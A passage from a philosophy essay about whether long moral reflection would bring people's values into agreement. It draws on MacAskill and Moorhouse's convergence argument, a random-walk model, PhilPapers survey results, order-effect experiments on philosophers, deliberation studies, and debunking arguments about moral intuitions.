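William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whose doubts about the historical argument appeared in the last section, also argue more generally that important moral differences would remain. In their Forethought essay, they ask whether there would be "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", meaning that most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good and would be significantly motivated to bring it about. They assume reasonably good conditions, in which no major obstacle, such as an early decision that later generations could not reverse, stops people from acting on what they have learned.

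The motivation they have in mind is a desire to do whatever is best. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she learned that something else was better, she might switch to it, or she might carry on because her real concern is helping the poor. She has the right kind of motivation only if she would switch.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that few people are like this. They imagine someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He might suspect that after countless years of reflection he would see no reason to put his partner's interests above a stranger's, but he wouldn't necessarily give the money to a stranger now.

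They also set a high standard for agreement, because they assume from a companion essay that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. If so, people who agree about almost everything could still fail to reach one of those futures because of one remaining difference.

### If there are moral truths

MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but still far from certain. If moral truth doesn't depend on what people want, it may be very different from what they want, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would probably strike most people as weird, or even alien.

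Suppose the total view is right that Z is better than A, and that a thousand years of thought would show this to anyone. Internalists about moral judgment think that believing something is morally better necessarily gives a person some motivation to pursue it. If they are right, people who don't want to be moved towards Z might refuse to hear the arguments, much as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If externalists are right that moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people, everyone might come to believe that Z is better and still not care, like people who think they ought to give more to charity and never do.

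Once people had more wealth than they could use for themselves, even a slight wish to do good might determine what happened to the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some selfish wishes have no natural limit, since a person could always want to own another galaxy. They also estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which could earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as weak evidence that people would not spend a much larger share of their wealth on others even if they were vastly richer.

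The claim that the truth would probably seem alien needs more support. Arithmetic doesn't depend on what we want either, and much of it is familiar. And if moral truth were far from our present judgments, it is unclear how people who began with those judgments would find it. A realist who thinks we can discover moral truth by reflecting has some reason to expect that we already believe parts of it, such as that agony is bad. Other parts might still be hard to accept, and Z could be among them.

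### If there are no independent moral truths

MacAskill and Moorhouse then suppose that realism is false and focus on subjectivism. Its simplest form, which relies on people's present preferences, leaves little room for convergence. Each person has a special concern that they themselves should not starve, so society can't converge on what each person now wants.

Idealising subjectivism offers more hope of convergence, because our improved selves might agree. They probably would if there were one correct way to improve a person. But people often become subjectivists because they doubt that such objective standards exist, so it would be strange for them to accept one for reflection. If each person instead chooses how to reflect, the results depend on questions that facts and consistency leave open, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call free parameters.

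Their main example concerns two people who both become classical utilitarians, meaning they accept total utilitarianism and think welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. They might agree about which physical systems are conscious and still disagree about which experiences are best. One might favour calm bliss, for example, and the other intense joy. A realist could say that one experience really is better, but a subjectivist can't appeal to any such fact, and there may be no inconsistency in either person's views to correct.

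Future technology could make possible a vast range of experiences that nobody has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, despite our shared human nature, human preferences are far too imprecise to lead everyone to favour the same one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two utilitarians favour different experiences, and each thinks the other's favourite produces only a hundredth as much value from the same resources. Each would then think that a future devoted to the other's favourite had lost 99 per cent of the value it could have contained.

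Non-utilitarians would have even more to disagree about. They would need to settle what welfare is, whether anything else matters, and how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. They would also have to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give simple theories that conflict with intuitions and how far they were willing to move from their present values.

This is a good argument against complete agreement, but many questions don't require complete agreement. The two classical utilitarians disagree about how to make the best possible world, but they both think that Z is better than A, because the example specifies how much welfare each life contains.

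For the same reason, we should be careful with another of the essay's conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many people expect humans to converge with one another but not with aliens or artificial minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this has become less plausible, because shared human nature is too weak to settle all the details. They think it more likely that either something about the world would draw very different minds to the same values, or there would be almost no convergence at all. They may be right about the details, but a shared human psychology could still lead people to agree on broader questions, such as whether any number of lives like those in Z could be better than A.

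### Reflection as a random walk

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, people may agree as much as they do now because they have reflected so little. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, but if they each walk 100 miles, even a small difference in direction will take them far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare reflection to a partly random walk through a space of moral views, in which people who begin together tend to spread out.

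The essay gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose two people start at the same point in a field, and each turn they each take a step of length 1 in an independent random direction. The average squared distance between them grows, even though their steps are as likely to bring them together as to drive them apart. Each person's step adds 1 to that average, so each turn adds 2. After n turns the average squared distance is 2n, and its square root, √(2n), is a standard measure of how far apart they typically are. This is about 14 after 100 turns and 141 after 10,000.

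Suppose something draws both people towards the same point, which for simplicity is where they started. Before each random step, each person moves 10 per cent of the way back to it. If v is one person's average squared distance from the point, it becomes 0.9²v + 1 after the pull and the step. It stops changing when v = 0.81v + 1, which gives v = 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The average squared distance between the two people is then twice this, about 10.5, so their typical separation levels off near 3.2. The table also includes a pull of 1 per cent.

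| Turns | Typical separation, no pull | 1% pull | 10% pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 14 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10 | 3.2 |

Even a weak pull makes an enormous difference in the long run, so the conclusion that people would spread out depends on whether a common pull exists. We can't learn that from the random walk, and it is hard to tell from how people have behaved so far. After 10 turns, two people with no pull are typically 4.5 apart, and two with a 1 per cent pull are 4.3 apart. If humanity has only just begun to reflect, its present disagreements would look much the same with or without a pull.

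A moral truth that people could recognise would be one common pull on their views. Human nature might be another, and it could keep people's views close together even if there were no moral truth, or if it kept them away from that truth. If the two people were drawn to different views, they would end up about as far apart as those views are. They could also be drawn towards each other, as people often are in conversation, and would then stay close together but could drift to any view.

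The random walk also assumes that people's steps are independent, which is doubtful. Nearly all philosophers move away from the average view when they consider the case of the million people in pain, for instance, and a shared step like this doesn't move them further apart. If good arguments often work this way, people will spread out much more slowly than in the random walk, though arguments about Z have not yet moved nearly everyone in the same direction.

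### Critics of the essay and the possibility of trade

Critics have objected that the essay assumes people would discover moral truths, if there are any, by reflecting. Perhaps people would instead discover them through a moral sense, which is more like seeing than reasoning. More reflection might then do little to bring people's moral views closer together, and artificial advisers without a moral sense could mislead them.

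Another criticism concerns the essay's comparison of a nearly ideal future to a small island that a ship might miss. Society may be more like a ship already sailing through better and worse waters. People who never agreed on the best destination could still agree on how to avoid the worst waters and reach much better ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't deny that partial agreement has value, but their standard of a nearly ideal future makes that value easy to overlook.

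They think the most likely way to reach a nearly ideal future is for some people to find the right values and trade with everyone else. In a shorter summary of the essay, Will MacAskill suggests that environmentalists who want to preserve natural ecosystems could have the Earth, while total utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible could have distant galaxies. Both would get most of what they want, because each group would give up something it cares about much less than the other does. The two classical utilitarians with different favourite experiences would find it harder to trade, since both would want every galaxy and neither would care much which ones they got. Trade also requires that the people with the right values have enough power to bargain, which critics think may be unlikely. Bargaining also makes threats possible. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals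 could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care gave him what he wanted. MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be.

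## What has happened when people reflected or deliberated

Nobody has reflected on ethics for a thousand years, but some people have thought about it for a living for thirty or forty, and researchers have asked others to think about a moral question for an extra minute or discuss it with strangers. If reflection makes people's values converge, these cases might show some sign of it.

### What philosophers believe

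In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers their views on thirty philosophical disputes, including whether they were deontologists, consequentialists or virtue ethicists, who start from what makes a good character. They repeated the survey in 2020 with a hundred questions. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it.

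In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 32 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards deontology, 31 per cent consequentialism and 37 per cent virtue ethics. Some chose more than one, and 18 per cent gave another answer. They agreed more about metaethics, where 62 per cent favoured moral realism and 26 per cent anti-realism. But the realists were divided about whether moral facts are part of the natural world.

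None of the hundred questions the organisers list in *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020) is about population ethics. The organisers considered a question on the non-identity problem, which concerns choices that affect who will ever exist, but left it out. So we can't learn from the survey how many philosophers prefer A to Z. We can't learn this from the joint statement by 29 scholars on the Repugnant Conclusion either, since people sign such statements because they agree with them. On the survey's question about what makes a life go well, 13 per cent favoured the view that only experience matters, which is close to what classical utilitarians believe, while 53 per cent favoured a list of several goods.

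Philosophers agree much more about some practical questions. Of those who answered, 82 per cent thought early abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75 per cent thought capital punishment impermissible. This might mean that people with different theories can reach the same verdicts by reflecting. It might also mean that philosophers have similar politics, since 53 per cent favoured socialism and 30 per cent capitalism.

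If further study of a question led to agreement, specialists should agree more than their colleagues do. Among those who picked one of the listed answers, 49 per cent of specialists in normative ethics favoured deontology, compared with 37 per cent of other philosophers. The specialists were therefore split almost evenly over deontology. Specialists in metaethics were more likely than others to accept non-naturalism, the view that moral facts exist but aren't natural facts (39 per cent against 29), and expressivism, a form of noncognitivism (16 per cent against 11). These views are on opposite sides of the dispute about realism, so specialising seems to go with greater confidence in rival positions as much as with agreement.

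### Eleven years later

The two surveys shared some questions, so we can compare answers from similar leading departments and from individuals who took part both times. The table gives the percentage of people who chose each answer and no other.

| | Similar departments, 2009 | 2020 | Same people, 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
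| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Other | 32.3 | 38.0 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |

One measure of disagreement is the chance that two people, picked at random from those who chose exactly one of the three ethical theories, chose different ones. An even split between the theories would make this chance 66.7 per cent. In the similar departments, it was 66.0 per cent in 2009 and 66.4 per cent in 2020. Among the people who answered both times, it rose from 64.7 to 66.4 per cent, mainly because consequentialism, which had been their most popular theory, lost support.

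The growth in "other" answers is harder to interpret. Perhaps more philosophers now think that each theory contains part of the truth, which would be a kind of convergence. But the 2020 survey also made it easier to choose several answers, and the comparison counts anyone who did so as "other".

Philosophers moved slightly towards agreement in metaethics. Among those in comparable departments who took a side, 67 per cent were moral realists in 2009 and 70 per cent in 2020. With samples of several hundred, a change that small could easily be chance. For most answers across the whole survey, the share of people choosing them changed by less than 2 percentage points among those who took part both times.

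### Who becomes a philosopher

Professional philosophers know the main arguments for the rival theories, have practice in finding mistakes, and have years to look for them, yet they are still about as divided over the three theories as they could be. This seems to be evidence against the view that reflection produces agreement. At the very least, knowing the arguments and having a normal human career to think about them are not enough to produce it.

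How much more we can infer depends on how people come to be philosophers. For example, among specialists in the philosophy of religion who took a side, 78 per cent believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. This is probably because people who already believe in God are keener to study the arguments for God's existence, though studying the arguments may instead convert people. Bourget and Chalmers say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

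In ethics, much less selection would be enough to produce the gap. Even if no philosopher ever changed their mind, a gap this large would appear if deontologists were only about one and a half times as likely as their colleagues to specialise in ethics. So we can't conclude from the specialists' greater sympathy for deontology that reflection pushes people towards it.

Selection could also make philosophers look more divided than reflective people in general would be. Someone who decides that utilitarianism is obviously correct has little reason to keep arguing about it, and may leave philosophy for work she thinks is more useful. Those who stay build careers on objecting to one another's work. Surveys also cover questions that philosophers still dispute, and leave out those on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun.

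But selection also works in the other direction. Most respondents trained in one tradition of philosophy, in one language, at departments that hire one another's students. A similar survey of reflective people from every culture might find more disagreement. I don't know of any simple way to tell which effect is larger, and without that the split is better evidence about the effects of a career in philosophy than about those of reflection.

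### The order of the cases

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the experimenter decides who reflects and on what. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman wanted to know whether philosophers' judgments about moral cases were steadier than other people's. Earlier studies had found that irrelevant details could sway people's moral judgments. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that some philosophers answered that nearly all the studies had tested people with no training, so the results might not apply to experts.

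Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave pairs of cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one pair, participants judged how much to blame a drunk driver who gets home safely and one who kills somebody. In another, they compared snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer him one's own. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other two groups. It shouldn't have affected the philosophers much if their judgments rested on settled principles.

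In their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they gave philosophers every chance to do better. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two versions of the trolley problem, a family of cases that most of the philosophers already knew:

- In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one.
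- In Push, someone can save the five only by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path.
- In Drop, someone can save the five by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path.

Each participant saw Switch and one of the other two cases, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Half of them, chosen at random, were also told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and imagining how they would respond to different versions of the case. This half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case instead of 49.

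People rated Switch 3.2 on average (mildly good) when they saw it first, and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they saw it after Push or Drop. The gap is 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call a medium effect. Order made less difference to Drop (0.31) and Push (0.18).

The order of the cases also changed whether people thought they were morally alike. When Switch came first, 24 per cent gave both cases the same rating, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first. People who have just condemned pushing the hiker seem to feel some pressure to condemn flipping the switch too, but those who have just approved of flipping the switch seem to feel less pressure to approve of pushing.

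Neither philosophical training nor instructions to reflect detectably reduced these effects. Among the 104 philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same rose from 26 per cent when Switch came first to 56 per cent when it came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42 to 52 per cent. The difference between these groups could be due to chance, but there is no sign that specialising helped. Being familiar with the problem, claiming expertise on it, or having a stable opinion about it before the experiment didn't help either. Instructions to reflect did make people less likely to rate the two cases the same (39 per cent, compared with 54 per cent of the rest).

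The participants also read about a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everybody and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same choice described by how many would die. A second version used a nuclear accident. In the first such case they saw, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the description counted deaths, and 32 per cent when it counted lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83 and 43 per cent.

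The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that this might not be a mistake. People could read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect when people saw it in the second case. Instead, people's answers moved closer to an even split, perhaps because they were trying to be consistent with their earlier answers.

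### Why order would matter for convergence

If people's views depend on which case they see first, some of the disagreement in surveys may be noise. Two philosophers who seem to disagree about Switch might have given the same answer if they had read the questions in the same order. This is mildly encouraging for convergence, because a thousand years would give everyone time to see the cases in every order.

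Less encouragingly, people may build on their first reactions. In the 2012 experiment, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch before Push accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw them in the other order. The doctrine says it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. If a philosopher then used the doctrine to judge new cases, the order in which she saw the first two could affect her whole moral view. Reflective equilibrium wouldn't necessarily expose this, since her principles and judgments would fit together.

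That result did not replicate in 2015, when 59 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 62 per cent of those who saw it second. But a related effect appeared. Philosophers who had read Drop were more likely than those who had read Push to say that it is morally better to harm someone face to face than from a distance (32 per cent compared with 22 per cent). The experiment detected no such difference among non-philosophers. Perhaps philosophers are better at bringing their principles into line with their judgments, and so are more likely to base a principle on a judgment that depended on which case they happened to read. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the effects appeared in some experiments and not in others.

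The 2020 PhilPapers Survey gives a reason not to generalise too far from trolley cases. Its organisers randomised the order of questions and tested all 9,900 ordered pairs for order effects. Only two effects passed a strict test, and one would be expected to pass by chance. One of the two was the effect of the footbridge case (which resembles Push) on the trolley case (which resembles Switch). Of the philosophers who would not push the man, 84 per cent would divert the trolley if they saw that case first, compared with 67 per cent if they saw the footbridge first. Seeing the footbridge first made no significant difference to which ethical theory respondents chose, so philosophers' general theories may be much steadier than their reactions to a few difficult cases.

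The same effect may explain part of a change that looks like the result of reflection. Among people who took both surveys, the share who would divert the trolley fell from 75 per cent in 2009 to 67 per cent in 2020. Only the 2020 survey included the footbridge question, so some of them may have changed their answer because they had just read that question.

### Other influences that training leaves in place

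Influences other than order also persist after training. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found in 2013 that philosophers' moral judgments depended on whether they imagined themselves or somebody else in the situation. The effect was about as large as in other people, but in the opposite direction. If that is right, training can replace one bias with another.

Personality may matter more for convergence than order effects do, since it lasts. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) used a test of knowledge to identify experts on the free will debate. Extraversion, a partly heritable trait, still influenced the experts' judgments about freedom and responsibility. Order effects might average out over a long enough period of thought, but an extravert who thinks for a thousand years may well remain an extravert. Unless we think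 an idealisation procedure should remove extraversion, it could keep people's views apart indefinitely.

Philosophers do have some advantages. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. These skills should help people find contradictions and factual mistakes. But they apply to questions with a recognised standard of success, which Mackie thought moral disputes lack.

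### Groups that had to agree

Most people don't reflect on moral questions alone, but argue about them with friends. This can lead to group polarisation, in which people who start on the same side become more extreme after talking to one another. Three people who rate an act 7, 8 and 9 out of 10 for acceptability might all leave the discussion at 9, so that they agree more but are more extreme on average. Two people who start at 0 and 10 and end at 2 and 8 are closer together and less extreme, but still on opposite sides. We therefore have to ask whether an experiment measured agreement or moderation.

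*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports two large experiments in which people first judged individually how acceptable a controversial action was in each of several moral scenarios. They then discussed their opinions in groups of three and tried to agree on a rating. Some groups, but not all, reached agreement.

The groups that succeeded often had members who held extreme opinions without being very sure of them, and someone who was confident in a moderate opinion. Navajas and colleagues call these confident moderates "confident grays", and found that they had the most influence on the group's rating. They apparently act as mediators.

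This mechanism is worrying for anyone who wants agreement to be a guide to the truth, because the confident moderate would have had the same influence if one of the extremes had been correct. For example, a mediator between an abolitionist and a slaveholder might have persuaded them to compromise. The makeup of the group also mattered, so the same person might have agreed to a different rating in a different group.

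Agreement may be easier to reach than people expect. In *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, a conference poster by Niella and Hodges (2020), pairs of people talked face to face and tried to agree on how right or wrong something was. Other participants only imagined such a conversation and predicted whether they would reach agreement. The real pairs agreed more often than these participants predicted. Some of our pessimism about moral disagreement may come from never having tried to resolve it with the other person.

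Participants in both experiments were asked to find a shared answer, which may differ from what each of them believed. Someone might accept a 5 to be polite or to finish sooner, while still privately thinking 8. A better design has people judge the cases alone, then together, and then alone again. When groups of four or five did this with a mixture of real-life and invented dilemmas, their joint judgments differed from the private judgments they made both before and after the discussion. People moved away from the joint judgments once they no longer had to agree, so they seem not to have been convinced by them.

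The American political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, in which organisers survey a random sample of the public, then bring the respondents together, often for a weekend, to read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts. At the end they repeat the survey. This process is closer to reflection than a short conversation is, and participants do not have to agree on a position because they answer privately.

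Even so, the average opinion can move without people agreeing any more than before. If everyone became 1 point more favourable to a policy, the average would rise by 1 and their disagreements would be just as large. The polls also tend to concern public policy, which depends heavily on facts. Two people may agree more about pensions after a weekend of briefings because they learned what the pensions would cost, but no briefing of that kind would help with A and Z. And to find out whether a change lasted, researchers would have to survey the same people again later, such as after a year back among their friends.

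### From minutes to a thousand years

The reflection condition in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment added less than a minute of thought to each trolley case. It is good evidence that telling people to think carefully does not immediately remove order effects, but we can't infer from it what a thousand years of reflection would do.

But the experiment also compared people who had previously done very different amounts of thinking. Some had never heard of the trolley problem, some had a general training in philosophy, and some had specialised in ethics for much of their lives. Order effects did not shrink from each of these groups to the next, as we would expect if reflection gradually reduced them, so the results show no trend that we could use to estimate what more time would do. Anyone who expects the thousand years to remove such effects has to rely on something these people lacked,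 such as greater intelligence or reliable feedback about their mistakes.

Philosophers' careers are the closest thing we have to the reflection at issue, but the results there are also hard to extrapolate. Between 2009 and 2020, the proportion of realists among those in the similar departments who took a side rose by about 3 percentage points. This is a poor basis for a forecast, since the change may be chance and younger philosophers replaced older ones during that time. If the trend continued, everyone who took a side would be a realist in a little under 120 years. Over the same period, the split among the three ethical theories became very slightly more even, and extending that trend would lead to permanent disagreement.

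A forty-year career is also short compared with a thousand years of reflection, which may matter. A philosopher spends much of her career teaching, marking essays and defending things she wrote when she was young, so she has little time to start again from different premises. Her successors can read her arguments, but they start with their own intuitions and have to repeat much of the work. Persistent disagreement among philosophers should therefore make us doubt that ordinary reflection will end it, but only slightly more doubtful that people with far more time, better memories and no reputations to protect would agree.

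A more informative experiment would last decades. Researchers could give students the central cases of population ethics in randomly assigned orders and ask for their views every few years. If the groups' views differed at first but later converged, the order effects would look temporary. If the groups still disagreed after a lifetime of study, the order in which people first read the cases might affect whether they end up preferring A or Z.

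## When a moral intuition counts as a bias

If a student prefers A to Z only because she read about A first, most people would call her preference a bias. Some defenders of total utilitarianism also call people's aversion to Z a bias, whatever order they read the cases in, but they may mean something different by the word. "Bias" has at least four meanings in these debates, and an intuition can be a bias in one sense but not in another.

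The meanings of "bias" are easier to tell apart in a simpler case. Beckstead (2013), in *On the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future*, describes research in which people were more willing to help one child they could identify than eight they could not. In another study, people donated substantially more to house a needy family when they read that the family "has been selected" than when they read that it "will be selected". Suppose that Ruth gives $50 to help a hungry girl whose photograph she has seen, and nothing to help eight equally hungry children she will never see. The girl seems to her to have a stronger claim on her help. Is that intuition a bias?

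### Four things "bias" can mean

Ruth might be responding to something she considers irrelevant. If we asked her whether appearing in a photograph gives a child a stronger claim to help, she would probably say no. In that case, her intuition is a bias by her own standards. Peter Unger argued that many moral intuitions are like this (discussed in Huemer 2008, *Revisionary Intuitionism*). For example, when somebody will suffer a serious loss, people find it harder to justify moving a person into an object than moving the object into the person, a distinction Unger thinks is silly.

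Bias in this sense is the easiest to establish, because we need to know only what Ruth thinks matters, not what really matters. But discovering it doesn't tell her what to change. She could help the other eight as well, stop helping the girl, or decide that seeing someone matters after all. (Giovanni had a similar choice about the drowning child and the suit.)

Someone else might call Ruth's intuition a bias because of where it came from. For most of human history people could help only those near them, so natural selection may have given us a strong response to suffering we can see or hear and a much weaker one to other suffering. If that process was unrelated to who has the stronger claim to help, her intuition has an unreliable origin, whether or not she thinks visibility matters.

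A judgment can also depend on something irrelevant without having an unreliable origin. In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, Demaree-Cotton imagines that an experimenter makes her angry and then asks her to judge somebody's conduct. Her anger makes her take the question seriously and think carefully about who suffered and whether it was unjust, and she concludes that the person acted wrongly. In a cheerful mood, she would have daydreamed and guessed that the conduct was fine. Her judgment depends on her mood, but she reached it by good reasoning. The photograph might affect Ruth in the same way, by making her think about what hunger is like for a child. Her mistake would then be neglecting the other eight rather than responding to the girl.

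Ruth's intuition could also be a bias in the sense that it conflicts with a better supported principle, such as that people in equal need have equal claims. That depends on how good the case for the principle is, and her intuition is some evidence against the principle. If our only reason for calling her intuition a bias is that it conflicts with the principle, we can't defend the principle by dismissing her intuition as a bias.

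Bias is easier to identify when people are pursuing their own interests than when they are making moral judgments. Many would take $10 today over $15 next month, but few would take $10 in twelve months over $15 in thirteen. Their preferences change merely because time passes, and they can end up worse off by their own standards. Beckstead points out that we have no comparable agreed standard for moral error and that calling something a bias is always partly a claim about how people ought to reason.

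Finally, a bias can be defined as whatever reflection would remove, as in the earlier question about the recoil from Z. *Future-proof ethics* describes a similar standard, which is to make decisions one will later approve of after more thinking and learning. On this definition, reflection would remove Ruth's biases simply because of what the word means, so it doesn't follow that she would stop favouring the girl. To know whether she would, we would have to say how she reflects and then predict the result. If she still favoured the girl after a thousand years of reflection, her intuition wouldn't be a bias in this sense, even if she agreed that the photograph was irrelevant and couldn't stop it from influencing her.

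These meanings are easy to confuse. Someone might call the recoil from Z a bias because it has an evolutionary explanation, then infer that it will disappear because reflection removes biases. That prediction needs its own evidence, since an intuition with an unreliable origin may survive reflection.

### Error without an independent truth

A realist can say that Ruth is mistaken if the girl's claim is in fact no stronger than the others'. A subjectivist has to explain the mistake without appealing to such an independent fact, and Huemer doubts that this is possible. According to an online summary of his article *Revisionary Intuitionism*, a subjectivist should think conspicuousness obviously matters morally, because it affects our moral attitudes, which on the subjectivist's view constitute the moral facts.

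This is a good objection to the simplest form of subjectivism, but idealising subjectivism allows for mistakes. Ruth might want her giving to depend on need, and be dismayed to learn how much a photograph affects it. She might also falsely believe that the charity is more likely to reach a child it can name. An idealising subjectivist can treat both as errors that Ruth would correct on reflection. *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May, 2019) also says that any plausible theory of morality leaves room for error, even if moral truths depend on people's responses.

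But suppose Ruth knew all the facts, had thought carefully, and was content to favour children she could see. A subjectivist would then find no error in her attitude. Its evolutionary origin wouldn't make it mistaken, because on this view attitudes don't have to match any independent moral truth. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, notes the odd consequence that someone who came to accept realism might have to change her mind about whom to help, although she had learned nothing new about the people who needed help.

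Beckstead considers a related problem for theories on which morality is about idealised preferences. If they are right, people who defended slavery may have made fewer moral errors, by their own standards, than we usually think. He counts this against such theories, because it is independently plausible that people made serious errors. A subjectivist can reply that slaveholders would have changed their minds if they had reflected properly, but that prediction may be false for some of them.

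### The general debunking argument

People who think an intuition has an unreliable origin often go on to make a debunking argument. Applied to Ruth, it goes like this:

1. Ruth believes that the girl has a stronger claim because natural selection made people respond more to suffering they can see.
2. Natural selection does not track the truth about who has the stronger claim.
3. So Ruth's belief loses its support.

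Roughly, a process tracks the truth if it would tend to produce a different belief if the truth were different. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother, whose admiration for her son fails this test because she would admire him just as much if he did the opposite. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, describes arguments that move from a claim about what does or doesn't explain our beliefs or other mental states to the conclusion that those states are in poor epistemic standing. He finds such arguments in debates about colour, mathematics, free will and religion.

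To establish the premise about the cause, one must show that the cause explains the belief in a way that leaves no room for good reasons. Showing that natural selection had some influence isn't enough. Kahane observes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musical, but this casts no doubt on relativity. Kahane also mentions a speculation that Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, Marx might then have looked for good reasons for his views and kept them because of what he found.

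A realist may think good reasons often play a part in moral belief. According to *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, if we sometimes believe things because we recognise real moral reasons, an explanation of those beliefs that cites only scientifically accessible causes is incomplete, as it would be for competent mathematical beliefs. Ruth's case is fairly easy for the debunker, since she has no argument for favouring the girl. The debunker also doesn't need the exact evolutionary story. Kahane points out that if our response to visible suffering had arisen by chance, and not because it was useful, it would hardly be a better guide to the truth.

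Biology and psychology can't establish the premise about truth without some idea of what matters morally. Kumar and May use the example of racial bias in judgments about crime. If psychologists showed that a defendant's race affected how much people blamed him, we would stop trusting those judgments, because we are already confident that race by itself is irrelevant to blame. In Ruth's case we need the premise that visibility is irrelevant. Someone who thinks encountering a person creates a special claim will deny this, however much evidence we gather about our ancestors.

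Sometimes we can argue for such a premise. In a study Beckstead describes, people preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving the same number in a camp of 250,000. He replies that if the proportion mattered, a charity could strengthen our duty to help by dividing a large camp into smaller ones. His reply is persuasive, but it is a moral argument.

Kumar and May think that anyone who tries to debunk a large class of moral beliefs faces a dilemma. Clearly distorting influences, such as the order or wording of cases, tend to be too weak to be the main basis of many beliefs, while stronger influences are usually not clearly distorting. In most of the studies they consider, changing the order or wording moved people's answers slightly or not at all. The Switch case in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later experiment is an exception. Kumar and May recommend debunking much narrower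 sets of beliefs, by finding two cases that people judge differently and showing that the cases differ only in a way that doesn't matter.

If both premises are true, Ruth should stop relying on her intuition, but she has not learned that it is false. Huemer distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a belief false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that its source is reliable. A debunking argument gives Ruth an undercutting defeater. If she found out that her thermometer was stuck at 30 degrees, she would have no reason to believe that it was 30 degrees outside, or that it wasn't.

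Kahane's main objection is that debunking arguments are hard to limit to the intuitions debunkers want to reject. Natural selection may explain why Ruth ignores the eight children, but it also explains why she cares about the girl, so the explanation doesn't settle whether she should help all nine or none. Kahane imagines a man who counts the blades of grass in his own backyard. We could tell him that his grass is nothing special and that, if he counts any, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, so is counting more of it. Our belief that pain is bad also has an obvious evolutionary explanation, and utilitarians need that belief.

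Kahane concludes that if evolutionary debunking works at all, it will overturn far more than its proponents expect. He seems right about arguments that rely only on an evolutionary origin. Narrower arguments, which reject a specific influence on our judgment, are less likely to overturn too much. For example, we can decide that seeing a photograph of a hungry person is morally irrelevant without having to conclude that the person's hunger is irrelevant too.

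### What debunking does to a probability

We can use probabilities to see what a successful debunking argument achieves. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose we give a moral theory a probability of 0.5 before considering an intuition that contradicts it. People would have this intuition with probability 0.3 if the theory were true and 0.9 if it were false. When we learn that they have it, the theory's probability becomes

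(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25.

Now suppose psychologists convince us that people would have the intuition with probability 0.9 whether or not the theory were true. The calculation becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5.

Debunking the intuition removes an objection to the theory but doesn't give us any reason to believe it.

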